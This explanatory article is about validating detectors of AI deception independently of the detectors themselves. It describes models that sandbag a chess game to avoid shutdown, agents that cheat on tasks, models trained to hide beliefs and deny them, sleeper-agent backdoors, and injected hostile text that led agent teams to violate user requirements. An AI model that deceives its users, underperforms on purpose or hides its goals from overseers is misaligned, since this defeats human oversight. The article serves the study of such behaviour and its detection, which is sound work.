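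The third obstacle is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. When the prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", the model identified itself as Gemini again as soon as they told it to stop role-playing. They think that in the first case Gemini had accepted the new identity, so its false statements were sincere. If so, a test that labelled those statements as lies would penalise a detector for correctly classifying them as honest.

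Even the text of an answer can be hard to label as honest or deceptive. MASK checks each reply against one proposition. In one case, the proposition was that a church's staff knew about rodents in the building. The model admitted this to a visitor, but it also made up a professional pest-control service and claimed that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK marked the reply as honest, while a second AI model that read the whole transcript called it deceptive. MASK was built mainly to compare how often different models lie, and labelling errors do less harm to that comparison than to a test of a detector.

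Poor labels make a detector's failure hard to interpret. *The Geometry of Lies* describes Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses. On one of its datasets, built from questions about hazardous knowledge, only a probe trained on the benchmark detected the lies. The other probes may be poor lie detectors, or the answers may have little in common with the lies those probes were trained on. The successful probe doesn't show which explanation is right, because it could have learned features peculiar to the benchmark.

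### The ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these obstacles. The most modest is to look for statements the model believes are false, regardless of its intentions. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, but a researcher still has to show that the model believed the opposite of what it said.

Using the model's written reasoning as the label works well when the model states its plan. But such labels favour a detector that looks for written admissions, the same problem that affected the labelling rule for the phrase filter.

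They are more hopeful about studying models at work, such as coding agents that cheat on a task. An agent's actions can contradict what it says, which gives better evidence of what it believes than another statement would. But natural cases have more possible explanations than staged ones, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all.

A detector built on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, and Smith and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They argue that without some strategic lies to test it on, nobody can show that it does, and that a company is unlikely to halt a valuable product because of an alarm nobody has validated. This is a strong argument against claims to detect strategic deception, but a weaker one against a detector meant only to find false statements that could hurt a user.

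### Asking the same question twice

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried to establish what a model believed by questioning it. They first asked a question neutrally and recorded the answer, then asked again under pressure, such as a role or a threat. If the second answer contradicted the first, they treated it as a candidate lie. In one setting, a model playing chess reads that it will be shut down if its rating rises above 1,200, and then picks a worse move than it would otherwise. The researchers built 12 such settings and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models.

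A contradiction is weak evidence of lying if the model was unsure to begin with. Suppose a model answers each question in a set correctly 70% of the time, with or without pressure. It will be right the first time and wrong the second on 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, of the questions. A rule that relied only on contradictions would classify all of those second answers as lies.

Hopkins and colleagues found this kind of noise in their own labels, especially for sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. When they had another model, GPT-5, review the candidates with the correct answers and details of each task, about 25% of the labels changed. For self-sycophancy, which concerns how a model treats its own earlier statements, the figure was 46%. GPT-5 could also be wrong, so these figures are not error rates. The researchers chose it because it agreed best with a human annotator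 on 65 examples, and they say they find even their best labels hard to trust. They also instructed GPT-5 not to infer intent, so its labels don't address strategic deception as Smith and colleagues define it.

The detectors were versions of Gemma 3 that the researchers trained to read a transcript and say whether it contained a lie. They trained the detectors on half the types of lie and tested them on all of them. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the types of lie used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, hardly better than asking the untrained model.

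If the researchers had tested only on new examples of the kinds of lies used in training, they would have reported 0.95. Those examples would have shared the training settings and any cues that came with them. Detectors also worked in settings similar to the ones they were trained on. One trained on false denials of a particular ability could also spot deliberately bad chess, which also involves pretending to be unable to do something. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

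Some of the low scores may be due to wrong labels. If a model playing a press officer has taken on that character's beliefs, its answer isn't a lie, and a detector is right not to flag it. Wrong labels would also affect the 0.95, because it measures how well a detector predicts the labels, including any that are wrong.

Asking a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, whether the tested model had lied gave an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. The staging may explain part of that score, because in some settings the system prompt explicitly told the tested model to lie, and a reader with the whole transcript will see that instruction. Models also did better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked "Did you lie?"

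### Training the deception in

Instead of prompting a model, researchers can train it until it has the hidden behaviour. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for experiments. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears, and a follow-up study reported that simple probes could catch them. The trigger makes the examples easy to label. But Smith and colleagues question whether such a model is deceiving anyone. They think the follow-up study suggests that it is carrying out a conditioned reflex. If so, catching it is only weak evidence that a probe would catch a model that makes plans.

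A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then trained 13 model organisms of their own from two recent Qwen models, and kept a training example only if the model's reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

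One of these models secretly believes that the user is a woman. When asked whether it knows the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that it does but should deny it, then answers that it doesn't. To check that this was more than a memorised routine, the researchers asked it to translate sentences into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Among models of this kind, the older Qwen used the expected gender in 60% of such cases and the newer one in 78%, compared with 49% for the best earlier model organism.

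The next table gives the median results for three detectors on these models and on lies that the researchers elicited only by prompting. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and the share of honest cases that a detector does not flag, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
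| Probe trained on instruction pairs | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.75, so it still scored lies above honest answers fairly often. Its balanced accuracy was near chance, which suggests that a threshold set on ordinary conversations was wrong for these models. In practice, an operator has to set the threshold before knowing how the probe will score lies.

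Training may not explain all three failures. The first and third detectors in the table were also near chance when the researchers used prompts instead of training to make the model keep the secret about the user's gender. They seem to do badly with this kind of lie, however it arises. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training is the more likely cause of its failure.

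A fourth detector, an AI judge that read the model's reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained-in lies. Cooney and colleagues warn that this score is partly an artefact, because they chose training examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which is what the judge looks for. Choosing cases this way makes the test circular, but it is hard to avoid. Researchers need some way of detecting a lie to prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, so the test leaves out lies that no method can detect.

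### The traces that training leaves

Training a behaviour into a model can also leave marks that have nothing to do with deceiving people. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 model organisms made by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts. These sets were narrow, and one consisted of documents containing false facts about baking cakes.

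The researchers ran each model on 10,000 pieces of random web text, before and after fine-tuning, and recorded the activations for the first five tokens. For each position they calculated the average difference:

δ = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before)

When the researchers translated δ into words, they got terms such as "Culinary", even though the web text had nothing to do with cakes. When they added a multiple of δ to a model's activations while it was writing, the text drifted towards the subject of the training. For example, a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers turned a joke about a barista into one about "cozy cat coffee".

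They then gave these clues to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. The agent got the broad subject right for 91% of the organisms when it could ask the model up to five questions, and for 82% when it could ask none. The best agent without the clues got 39% right, although it could ask 50 questions.

In the terms used for the phrase filter, the trace is a cue with close to 100% coverage in the test, but its coverage in real use could be much lower. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after the broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant, so a tool that relied on the trace would probably miss a harmful behaviour that emerged from such training. Taking the trace as a sign of deception would also cause false alarms, because a company may fine-tune a model on recipes for innocent reasons.

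The cause seems to be a kind of overfitting. The fine-tuning texts all share a subject, so a model predicts them slightly better if it represents that subject all the time. When the researchers removed the trace, the models got worse at predicting those texts.

This suggests mixing in unrelated text as a remedy. Adding one part ordinary web text to ten parts training documents weakened the trace considerably, and at equal parts the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. But the model may also absorb less of the behaviour. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama model tested, lost its trace with the smallest amount of unrelated text, but it also learned the false facts less well. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated text as a model can take without losing the behaviour, though they can't rule out other artefacts.

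### The same tools on differently trained models

If detectors were responding to the behaviour itself, their results shouldn't depend much on how the model was trained to show it. The best evidence on this comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. All 56 play a fictitious model called PRISM-4.

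Each behaviour has four models. Two learned it from transcripts of an assistant behaving that way, and two from documents describing PRISM-4 behaving that way. At first the models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. In each pair, one model learned only from examples of not confessing. The other was trained with a method called KTO, which also used its confessions as examples of what not to do, and this made it more secretive.

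An AI investigator then talked to each model, with or without an extra tool, and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool uses another AI model to write varied opening passages, which the model under investigation continues as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

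That average combines very different results. On models trained with documents, the tool's success rate was 86.6%, or 82.6% after KTO. On models trained with transcripts, the gain was modest and largely disappeared after KTO. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the tool suits the way the document-trained models learned. A model that has read 40,000 documents about its own quirks will probably reproduce some of them when asked to continue a document. A real developer would not write 40,000 documents about a flaw to train that flaw into a model.

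Tools that look inside the model varied in a similar way. Here is their average effect compared with conversation alone:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to keep quiet | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples of not confessing | up 6.7 points |
| Transcripts | Examples of not confessing | roughly none |
| Documents | KTO | down 3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | down 3.8 points |

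Someone who tested only the models in the first row would recommend these tools, but would advise against them after testing only those in the last row. The comparison may also overstate how well the tools work on the models in the first two rows, because the researchers developed the tools on 12 models that all learned to keep quiet from examples. On the hardest models, those trained with transcripts and KTO, nine of the twelve tools did worse than conversation alone, and some of them led the investigator to follow false leads.

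### What staged examples can support

The main argument for staging deception is that the researchers know the right answer. They can know how the model behaves. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each model through 50 scenarios and confirmed that it showed its quirk more often than the original model did. Researchers can also tell whether a model invents citations without knowing what it believes. Its beliefs are much harder to establish, as the surveyed model organisms show.

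How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues describe a weak hope and a strong one. Under the weak hope, a lie detector is one of several tools for catching harmful behaviour, and it can be useful even if it responds to something that is only correlated with lying. Under the strong hope, it supports confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a probability of at least 95% that the model does not believe it has a particular goal. They regard the strong hope as well out of reach for current methods. Staged behaviour can provide some evidence for the weak hope, provided the correlated feature isn't a product of the staging.

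Staged examples are also useful as a first test. If a detector can't find a lie that someone ordered, it seems unlikely to find one that a model tells for its own reasons. Ruling out detectors that fail this test is usually sensible and saves effort, but it assumes that the staged case and the real one have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues point out that a detector could respond to every strategic lie and ignore reflexes. Such a detector might fail on the sleeper agents and still be worth having. A failure counts more against a detector when researchers have some evidence of what the model believes, as Cooney and colleagues did.

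A test made only of positive examples also can't measure false alarms. All 56 AuditBench models have a hidden behaviour, and the investigator must make ten guesses each time, so the success rate is a kind of sensitivity and doesn't show how often the investigator would wrongly attribute a hidden behaviour to an ordinary model. One of the tools, which pushes a model's activations towards honesty, often made models report faults they did not have. Adding it cut the success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, and it would presumably mislead the investigator about ordinary models too.

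Staged examples are best suited to comparing tools, since every tool is tested on the same models and many errors in the labels affect all the tools. But the comparison holds only for the kind of staging used. Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which way best resembles future AI systems. Winning on all of these models is stronger evidence that a tool is better than winning on a single kind. However, the models in AuditBench are all narrow fine-tunes, and the main results come from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, so a cue common to all of them could still decide the ranking.

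Smith and colleagues suggest a staged test that doesn't require labelling each lie. Two equally able AI players play a game in which lying sometimes helps, and one of them gets the lie detector. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the time. Researchers would still have to check that the detector wasn't relying on cues other than lying. In the party game Werewolf, the players secretly cast as werewolves have the most reason to lie, so a detector could help its player by recognising the role rather than the lies. Testing it on related games would help to expose this. Current models also struggle to lie well without writing out a plan in private notes, and an opponent who could read those notes would probably spot the lies without a detector.

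## What changes when a generative model writes or grades the test?

An engineer who writes test transcripts by hand will run out of ideas after a few dozen. A language model can write thousands and then label them, so testing takes much less work. But the examples and labels then come from the same model, which may have been given a description of the detector.

### A test that restates the rule

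Suppose the engineer describes the phrase filter to a language model and asks it for 500 transcripts of a model misleading its user. The language model will probably write lines like "they'll never spot this" and "nobody is going to check". The transcripts might not share a single sentence, so this may look like a much harder test than the original fifty.

*Detection Testing & Validation*, an online guide for security teams that use AI, calls this fault "test-as-rule-restatement", in which an AI-generated test "just restates the rule's predicate in a different shape". The predicate is the condition that makes the rule fire. The guide also warns against testing only on generated log lines, and against checking that a rule fires on bad cases without measuring how often it fires on harmless ones. It recommends estimating the false-alarm rate on a sample of past records before a rule goes live.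 That would expose the filter's false alarms, but not the cases it misses.

The paraphrases test whether the filter recognises its cue in different wording. If it recognises only "the user won't notice", it will miss "they'll never spot this", and the engineer can add the new phrase. But all 500 transcripts contain an admission of what the model is doing, so the test still can't measure coverage. Mucus, the program that built packets from Snort's rules, also varied everything except the cue.

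Even without seeing the description, a language model may write examples that fit it. Asked for a transcript of a deceptive AI, it may well write one in which the AI admits its plan, since otherwise a reader could hardly tell that the AI was deceptive. Dietz and colleagues call a related problem "predictable secrets". Some tests rely on information that only the human judges have, which no longer protects the test once a language model can guess it. They suggest having a model guess the secret, substituting the guess for the real information, and seeing how much the results change. The engineer could similarly ask a model that has never seen the filter to guess its phrases. If the model guesses most of them, hiding the list did little to protect the test.

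Using the same model to grade the transcripts can inflate the measured sensitivity further. Suppose 400 of the 500 transcripts contain an admission and 100 show subtler concealment. The engineer has the model check them all and discards any it doesn't label misleading. If it accepts 95% of the transcripts with an admission and half of the others, 430 remain, and the share containing an admission rises from 80% to 88%. With the error rates from the earlier worked example, the filter's measured sensitivity rises from 76% to 84%, because most of the 70 discarded transcripts are ones it would have missed. Its real sensitivity is still 39%.

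A model's labels also limit what the test can count as correct. Dietz and colleagues quote the information-retrieval researcher Ian Soboroff, who argues that letting a language model write the answers makes that model a ceiling on performance. If a detector compares a model's answers with a log of that model's actions and catches a concealment that the labelling model overlooked, the test will count the catch as a false alarm.

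### When the judge is also part of the system

Dietz and colleagues say circularity arises when a language-model judge's output influences the design or training of the system it evaluates. This can happen by accident, for instance through shared training data or similar methods. They demonstrated the effect on search engines, where human judgements were available for comparison.

Dietz and colleagues used data from a 2024 competition organised by TREC, a long-running series of tests of search systems. Human assessors and UMBRELA, a language-model judge, had each graded how relevant documents were to each query. The researchers scored each of the top 60 systems, out of 75 submitted, once with the human grades and once with UMBRELA's. The score, NDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system puts relevant documents nearer the top. They then re-sorted every system's results by UMBRELA's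 grades, keeping the original order for ties, and scored them all again.

| Agreement between UMBRELA and human grades on which system is better | Original systems | Systems re-sorted by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Pairs of systems ranked in opposite orders | 8% | 18% |

Among the top 20 re-sorted systems, tau fell to 0.44, so UMBRELA's grades and the human assessors' grades ranked roughly 28% of system pairs in a different order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95, close to perfect, with UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the human grades.

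The re-sorting did improve the systems according to the human grades, so a developer has good reason to build UMBRELA into a search engine. But UMBRELA can't then measure the result. Once its grades have set the order of a list, that order is ideal by its own standard, and the score can be less than perfect only if the system failed to retrieve relevant documents.

This is an extreme case, because the re-sorting and the scoring used the same grades. A developer who used a different model or prompt would copy the judge less closely. But one of the original submissions already contained a language-model judge, and it scored 0.81 on UMBRELA's grades and 0.63 on the human assessors' grades. A single outlier is weak evidence, though it suggests that the problem can arise outside a simulation.

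Dietz and colleagues recommend using human annotators to break the circularity. They also advise against using a judge if the system under test may contain the same procedure or a closely related one. If the engineer tunes the phrase filter until it agrees with a language model's labels, that agreement is no longer evidence that the filter works.

### Image detectors and new generators

Detectors of AI-generated images show how well success on model-made examples carries over to real use. In the laboratory, researchers know which pictures are artificial because they run the image generator themselves, but they don't know whether a detector has learned something common to all artificial pictures or only the faint traces that one generator leaves.

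*Present and Future Generalization of Synthetic Image Detectors* (Bernabeu-Pérez, Lopez-Cuena and Garcia-Gasulla, 2024) trained five detectors, each on images from one generator or a pair of its versions. Each detector recognised more than 97% of new images from its own source as synthetic, but its average across the other four sources was between 43% and 61%. The detector trained on DALL-E 3 recognised 97.0% of images from recent versions of Midjourney but only 27.6% of those from early versions of Stable Diffusion.

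Besides coming from a different generator than a laboratory picture, a picture found online may show a different kind of subject, and websites may have shrunk and compressed it several times. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, warn that a detector may learn how a data set's makers handled their files instead of how to recognise artificial images. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) gives the example of GenImage, a widely used laboratory collection whose real and generated images are compressed differently. To reduce this cue, the researchers compressed all the generated images to the same quality before testing.

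The next table separates some of these changes. The scores measure different things, so they are comparable only within a row.

| What changed | Detector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Trained on DALL-E 3 | 97.7% | 61.4% (average of four) |
| Subject matter | SAFE | 88.4% | 58.6% |
| JPEG compression | Trained on six sources | 90.9% | 90.2% |
| Gaussian blur | Trained on six sources | 90.9% | 54.7% |

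The second row comes from Jia and colleagues and the others from Bernabeu-Pérez and colleagues. SAFE's 88.4% is an average over 13 generators absent from its training, so doing well on new generators did not mean it would do well on new subjects. The last two rows show how often a detector picked the correct source from six, including real photographs. One round of JPEG compression barely changed its accuracy, but blurring lowered it a lot. The blur mostly made the detector confuse one generator with another, since it still told real images from artificial ones with over 99% accuracy.

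Harsher treatment also affects whether detectors recognise AI images. Jia and colleagues compare detectors on AI images that had been re-digitised, for example by photographing a screen. The detector DIRE classified 79.4% of the whole collection correctly but recognised only 1.4% of the re-digitised AI images. GramNet recognised 79.5% of them, so the effect depends heavily on which cue a detector uses.

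### The same pictures after months online

Researchers can isolate the effect of resharing by keeping the picture the same and changing only its history. *TrueFake* (2025) did this by posting 60,000 images on three social networks and collecting the resulting versions. Karageogiou, Bammey and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Detection Performance throughout the Online Lifespan of Synthetic Images*, instead used pictures that other people had already spread. They collected 955 different files of four AI images that fact-checkers had exposed, one of the Pope and three that people had linked to the war in Gaza.

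The researchers tested twelve detectors that had all performed very well in their developers' own evaluations. With a fixed threshold, their balanced accuracy ranged from 43% to 73%, and six scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Most detectors did worse the longer a picture had been online. Since each picture's generator stayed the same, the decline must come from what happened to the files. Using other copies of a picture found online to help judge it raised balanced accuracy by 6.7% on average.

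Four pictures is a small basis for general conclusions. Some results also went the other way, and many detectors did better on copies that people had added text to or turned into memes. Karageorgiou and colleagues think these detectors were probably reacting to the editing. If so, the detectors would also flag a genuine photograph with a caption pasted on it.

Collecting more pictures online means finding a way to label them. According to *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026), the makers of the WildRF collection searched social media for hashtags such as #midjourney for artificial images and #nofilter for real ones. These labels don't depend on any detector. But people who tag a picture #midjourney aren't trying to fool anyone, so the collection leaves out pictures meant to deceive, which matter most.

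For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for pictures that had circulated as evidence for claims about real events. They accepted a picture as artificial only if they found evidence about that particular picture, such as an admission by its creator or the original photograph behind an edit. They did not use an image detector to choose the cases. The benchmark contains 600 AI-generated or edited images and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects.

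Each of the ten specialised visual detectors had a lower balanced accuracy on these images than its average on eight other benchmarks. The two detectors with the best averages elsewhere fell from 95.0% to 60.6% and from 92.3% to 55.9%. Resetting the thresholds would not fully solve the problem, because the detectors also became worse at ranking artificial images above real ones. Most of the loss came from missed fakes. Sensitivity dropped by 21 to 70 percentage points, while five of the ten detectors became better at accepting real photographs.

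An earlier online test showed the opposite pattern. Bernabeu-Pérez and colleagues' best detector recognised 92% of 99 AI images from the web, but it also flagged 73% of 121 real photographs as AI. Testing it only on the AI images would have suggested that it still worked well online.

Yu and colleagues also tested eight general-purpose AI models, which averaged a balanced accuracy of 73%, compared with 58% for the visual detectors. Part of the advantage may come from the text around a picture. On 126 AI images that could be tested both as whole posts and as pictures alone, cropping out the rest of the post cut the sensitivity of Gemini-3.8-Flash from 78% to 60%, and that of GPT-5.6-sol from 62% to 34%. A post may contain a caption or watermark disclosing that the picture is artificial, which a forger could leave out. The 73% average is for cropped pictures, so captions don't explain all of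 the advantage. But the models may also have recognised some well-known fakes, which would not help them with a new one.

### Reporting a guaranteed result as a sanity check

When a result follows from how a system was built, the simplest safeguard is to say so. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of AI agents that pass a user's requirements to one another. In one arrangement, software cryptographically signs the list of requirements so that the recipient can detect any later change. The mathematics guarantees detection unless someone breaks the signature scheme, so the paper reports this result "only as a sanity check".

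They then tested whether the list was right in the first place, which signing doesn't guarantee. When one line of hostile text was inserted before signing, the share of runs that ended in a violation of the user's requirements rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b.

Chen and colleagues also built a gate to check the list before signing, and it blocked every violation caused by these attacks. However, they had taken the gate's word lists from the templates used to write the attacks, so they call this result a "best case". That label prevents readers from mistaking the perfect score for a finding about attacks in general, but the gate's performance against differently worded attacks remains unknown. The gate also refused between 11.1% and 45.8% of harmless requests, depending on the model.

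### Using different models for different roles

Language models tend to give higher marks to text that resembles their own. Dietz and colleagues therefore suggest reserving one family of models for judging, or taking a majority vote among several judges and excluding any related to the system under test. They warn that some bias may remain because different companies train their models on overlapping text.

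*TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes exams about data such as heart traces and share prices. One model writes the questions as computer code, another checks them, and a jury of three models rates their quality. The code calculates the correct answers from the data, so they don't depend on the jury's opinion. To test for bias, the researchers replaced the usual question writer, Claude 4, with DeepSeek V3.2, from a different model family than the checker and the jury. They say this ensures "strict independence". The jury gave similar scores to both models' questions, which is evidence that it didn't strongly favour either model.

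They also compared juries drawn from a pool of five models, found that most agreed moderately or strongly, and concluded that the choice of jury introduces no bias. But any two three-member juries from a pool of five share at least one member, so some agreement is inevitable. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that all five models make.

Shared mistakes can make a panel of judges look more reliable while making its majority less accurate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose three judges each mislabel 10% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in only 2.8% of cases, and any two judges agree 82% of the time. Now suppose that all three mislabel the same 8% of cases, such as transcripts with mildly worded concealment, and make their other mistakes independently. Any two judges then agree 96% of the time, but the majority is wrong in 8.1% of cases.

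The image detectors share some blind spots. For 37% of the AI images in *WildAIGC-Bench*, at least three quarters of the detectors gave the label "real". Switching to a different kind of detector caught some of the missed images, but detectors of different kinds still missed many of the same ones.

Separating the families also doesn't prevent circularity in the choice of cases. Gwiazda and colleagues' program discards a type of question if weaker models do better on it than stronger ones, because this usually means that the question is faulty. But this filter also makes the exam more likely to confirm existing beliefs about which models are stronger. The researchers cite the fact that GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4o as evidence that the exam can separate good models from worse ones, but the filter makes this evidence weaker than it seems.

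A second judge is still worth using when the first has influenced the system. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) adjusted the internal weights of six models to make them refuse harmful requests more often. They used an automated judge, Llama-Guard, to pick the best adjustment for each model, then to grade the adjusted models on newly generated attacks. Testing on new attacks can reveal an adjustment that works only on the old ones, but not one that exploits a quirk of Llama-Guard. The researchers therefore also used Claude 4.6 Opus and human evaluators. These would expose a quirk peculiar to Llama-Guard, but Claude might misclassify some of the same misleading refusals.

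### Human audits of automated judges

People can catch mistakes that several models share, provided they don't approve the models' answers without checking them. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a language model's answer before making their own judgement tended to conform to it, even when it was demonstrably wrong. They call this the rubber-stamp effect, and suggest detecting it by adding deliberately wrong labels and rewarding annotators who find them. This tests whether annotators are paying attention, though they may spot a randomly flipped label more easily than a plausible mistake.

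This effect could influence the human check in *WildAIGC-Bench*. For each picture, GPT drafts a label and summarises the evidence, and human reviewers then verify the label. Reviewers have to check an original photograph or a creator's admission, which gives them a much stronger basis for a decision than looking at the picture and agreeing with GPT. But they see only candidates that GPT, Gemini or Qwen found and GPT then kept, so they can't add pictures that the models missed or GPT rejected. The benchmark also tests models from all three families. This overlap may matter little, because the search relies on news reports and fact-checks, not on how the models classify the pictures.

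In a blind audit, people label a random sample without seeing the model's verdicts, as Blair and Maron's lawyers did with documents that their searches had missed. For the phrase filter, the sample would have to include transcripts that the language model had rejected or labelled honest. The engineer should then compare the human labels with the model's case by case, because a matching ranking isn't enough to show that an automated judge can label transcripts correctly. Dietz and colleagues cite a study of conversational systems in which automated and human scores ranked the systems identically, but their agreement on individual labels was as low as 0.12.

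Blinding keeps the model's answer from swaying the auditor, but it doesn't remove mistakes that both make because they see the same evidence, as with the dentists who read the same X-ray as the AI. If the language model also wrote the transcripts, you can't measure the filter's coverage even with perfect human labels.

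## How is an independent criterion test built?

The whole test must be independent of the detector, not only its labels. This means that, given the target condition, no case is created, labelled or selected using the detector's cues or outputs.

"Given the target condition" is there because real misleading transcripts may well contain "the user won't notice" more often than honest ones. An independent test reproduces that difference if it exists, but adds no further link between the cue and the test. With T, C and D as before, let S mean that a case enters the test and L that a labeller calls it misleading. Independence then requires

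P(S | T, C, D) = P(S | T)

P(L | T, C, D) = P(L | T)

The equation for S means that containing the phrase doesn't change a transcript's chance of entering the test, whether the transcript is misleading or honest. This applies to people who write transcripts as well as those who collect them, because writing a case is a way of choosing it. The equation for L allows labellers to make mistakes, as long as the mistakes don't depend on the phrase or the filter's flags.

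A test can be independent of one detector but not of another. The second detector in the earlier example compared the model's answer with a log of its actions. If labellers use that log to decide who was misled, the test can be independent of the phrase filter, but not of the second detector, which uses the same log. A fair comparison of the two needs evidence that neither uses, such as the files the model left behind.

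### Contamination, deficiency and medical checklists

Psychologists who validate hiring tests have long had names for faults in a criterion, and the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) distinguishes two, contamination and deficiency. A criterion is contaminated when something irrelevant influences it, for instance when an assessor's rating of a practical task depends partly on the worker's race, gender or appearance. It is deficient when it leaves out part of what it should measure, for instance when the practical task represents a small or atypical part of the job.

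In a circular test, the detector itself contaminates the labels. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a textbook chapter from a society of workplace psychologists, lists a supervisor's expectations about an employee's qualifications among the influences that make performance ratings less accurate. A supervisor who has seen employees' hiring test scores may expect more of a high scorer and give a better rating, so the test will seem to have predicted a rating it influenced.

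Medical researchers approach the same problem through checklists. Reviewers use the University of Bristol's *QUADAS-2*, which Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues published in 2011, to judge studies of diagnostic tests. Two of its questions concern bias in the criterion, or reference standard. Reviewers consider whether the standard is likely to classify the target condition correctly, and whether the people who interpreted it did so without knowing the result of the test under study.

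A study can pass both questions even if its reference standard is not independent of the test. The original QUADAS explicitly included a question about this independence, which it defined as the test not forming part of the reference standard. QUADAS-2 has no such question in its standard list, though reviewers may add their own.

The standard questions for judging bias can miss overlap between a test and its reference standard. In *Gold Coast criteria for ALS diagnosis*, a 2026 review of rules for diagnosing a fatal nerve disease, the reviewers gave every study a low risk of bias for its reference standard because nobody had used the rules directly to make the final diagnosis. They warned that this did not make the diagnosis certain. Doctors probably consider many of the signs included in the rules, so applying the rules could lead to the same mistake about a patient that the doctors made.

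QUADAS-3 replaced QUADAS-2 in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers now have to describe the ideal trial for their question before they assess any study. An engineer can likewise describe the ideal trial of the phrase filter before assessing any test of it.

### Defining the target and choosing the evidence

The engineer starts by writing down what counts as misleading, without naming anything the filter looks for. "The model admits to hiding something" fails because it describes the cue the filter looks for. A better definition is that the model told the user something false about its work after receiving information that showed the statement was false. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a paper on training safety classifiers, similarly asked its annotators to describe in one sentence what a user wanted to achieve, leaving out any trick the user had tried to get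 past a model's safeguards.

Next, the engineer needs evidence that the filter has no access to. The filter's input is the transcript, but suppose the company also logs what the model's tools returned. If the log contains three failed software tests, and the model then told the user that every test had passed, a labeller can mark the answer as misleading without reading any of the reasoning.

Hiding the reasoning removes a source of contamination but leaves the criterion with some deficiency. The log records what information reached the model, but not what the model intended, and it can't reveal misleading advice on matters outside the log. This limitation is usually acceptable, provided that the engineer claims only that the filter finds false reports that can be checked against the log.

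The evidence also has to date from the right moment. A software test that failed when the model answered may pass by the time a labeller reruns it. The background document for *QUADAS-2* raises the same concern about patients who recover or get worse between two examinations. Some conditions take years to show, and the document puts the follow-up needed to confirm early multiple sclerosis at around ten years. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review in which studies with shorter follow-up tended to overestimate the sensitivity of the scans.

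Every case should get the same check, whether or not the detector flagged it. The background document describes a study of a blood test for clots in the lungs, in which researchers scanned the lungs of patients who tested positive but only followed up with patients who tested negative. Follow-up can miss a clot, so some clots that the blood test missed would have counted as correct negative results. An engineer would make the same mistake by checking the log for each transcript the detector flagged but only skimming the other transcripts.

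### Freezing the detector

The engineer should finalize the filter's phrase list, search patterns and rule for raising a flag before anyone runs it on the test cases. A detector that produces a score also needs a threshold chosen in advance. If researchers pick the threshold that works best on the test cases, part of its success on them will be due to chance, especially in a small study.

An engineer can tune a phrase list to the test. Suppose the filter misses a transcript containing "they'll never spot this" and the engineer adds the phrase. The filter may well have improved, but its new score on the same transcripts is partly circular because one of them supplied the phrase. The engineer needs new transcripts to measure the improvement.

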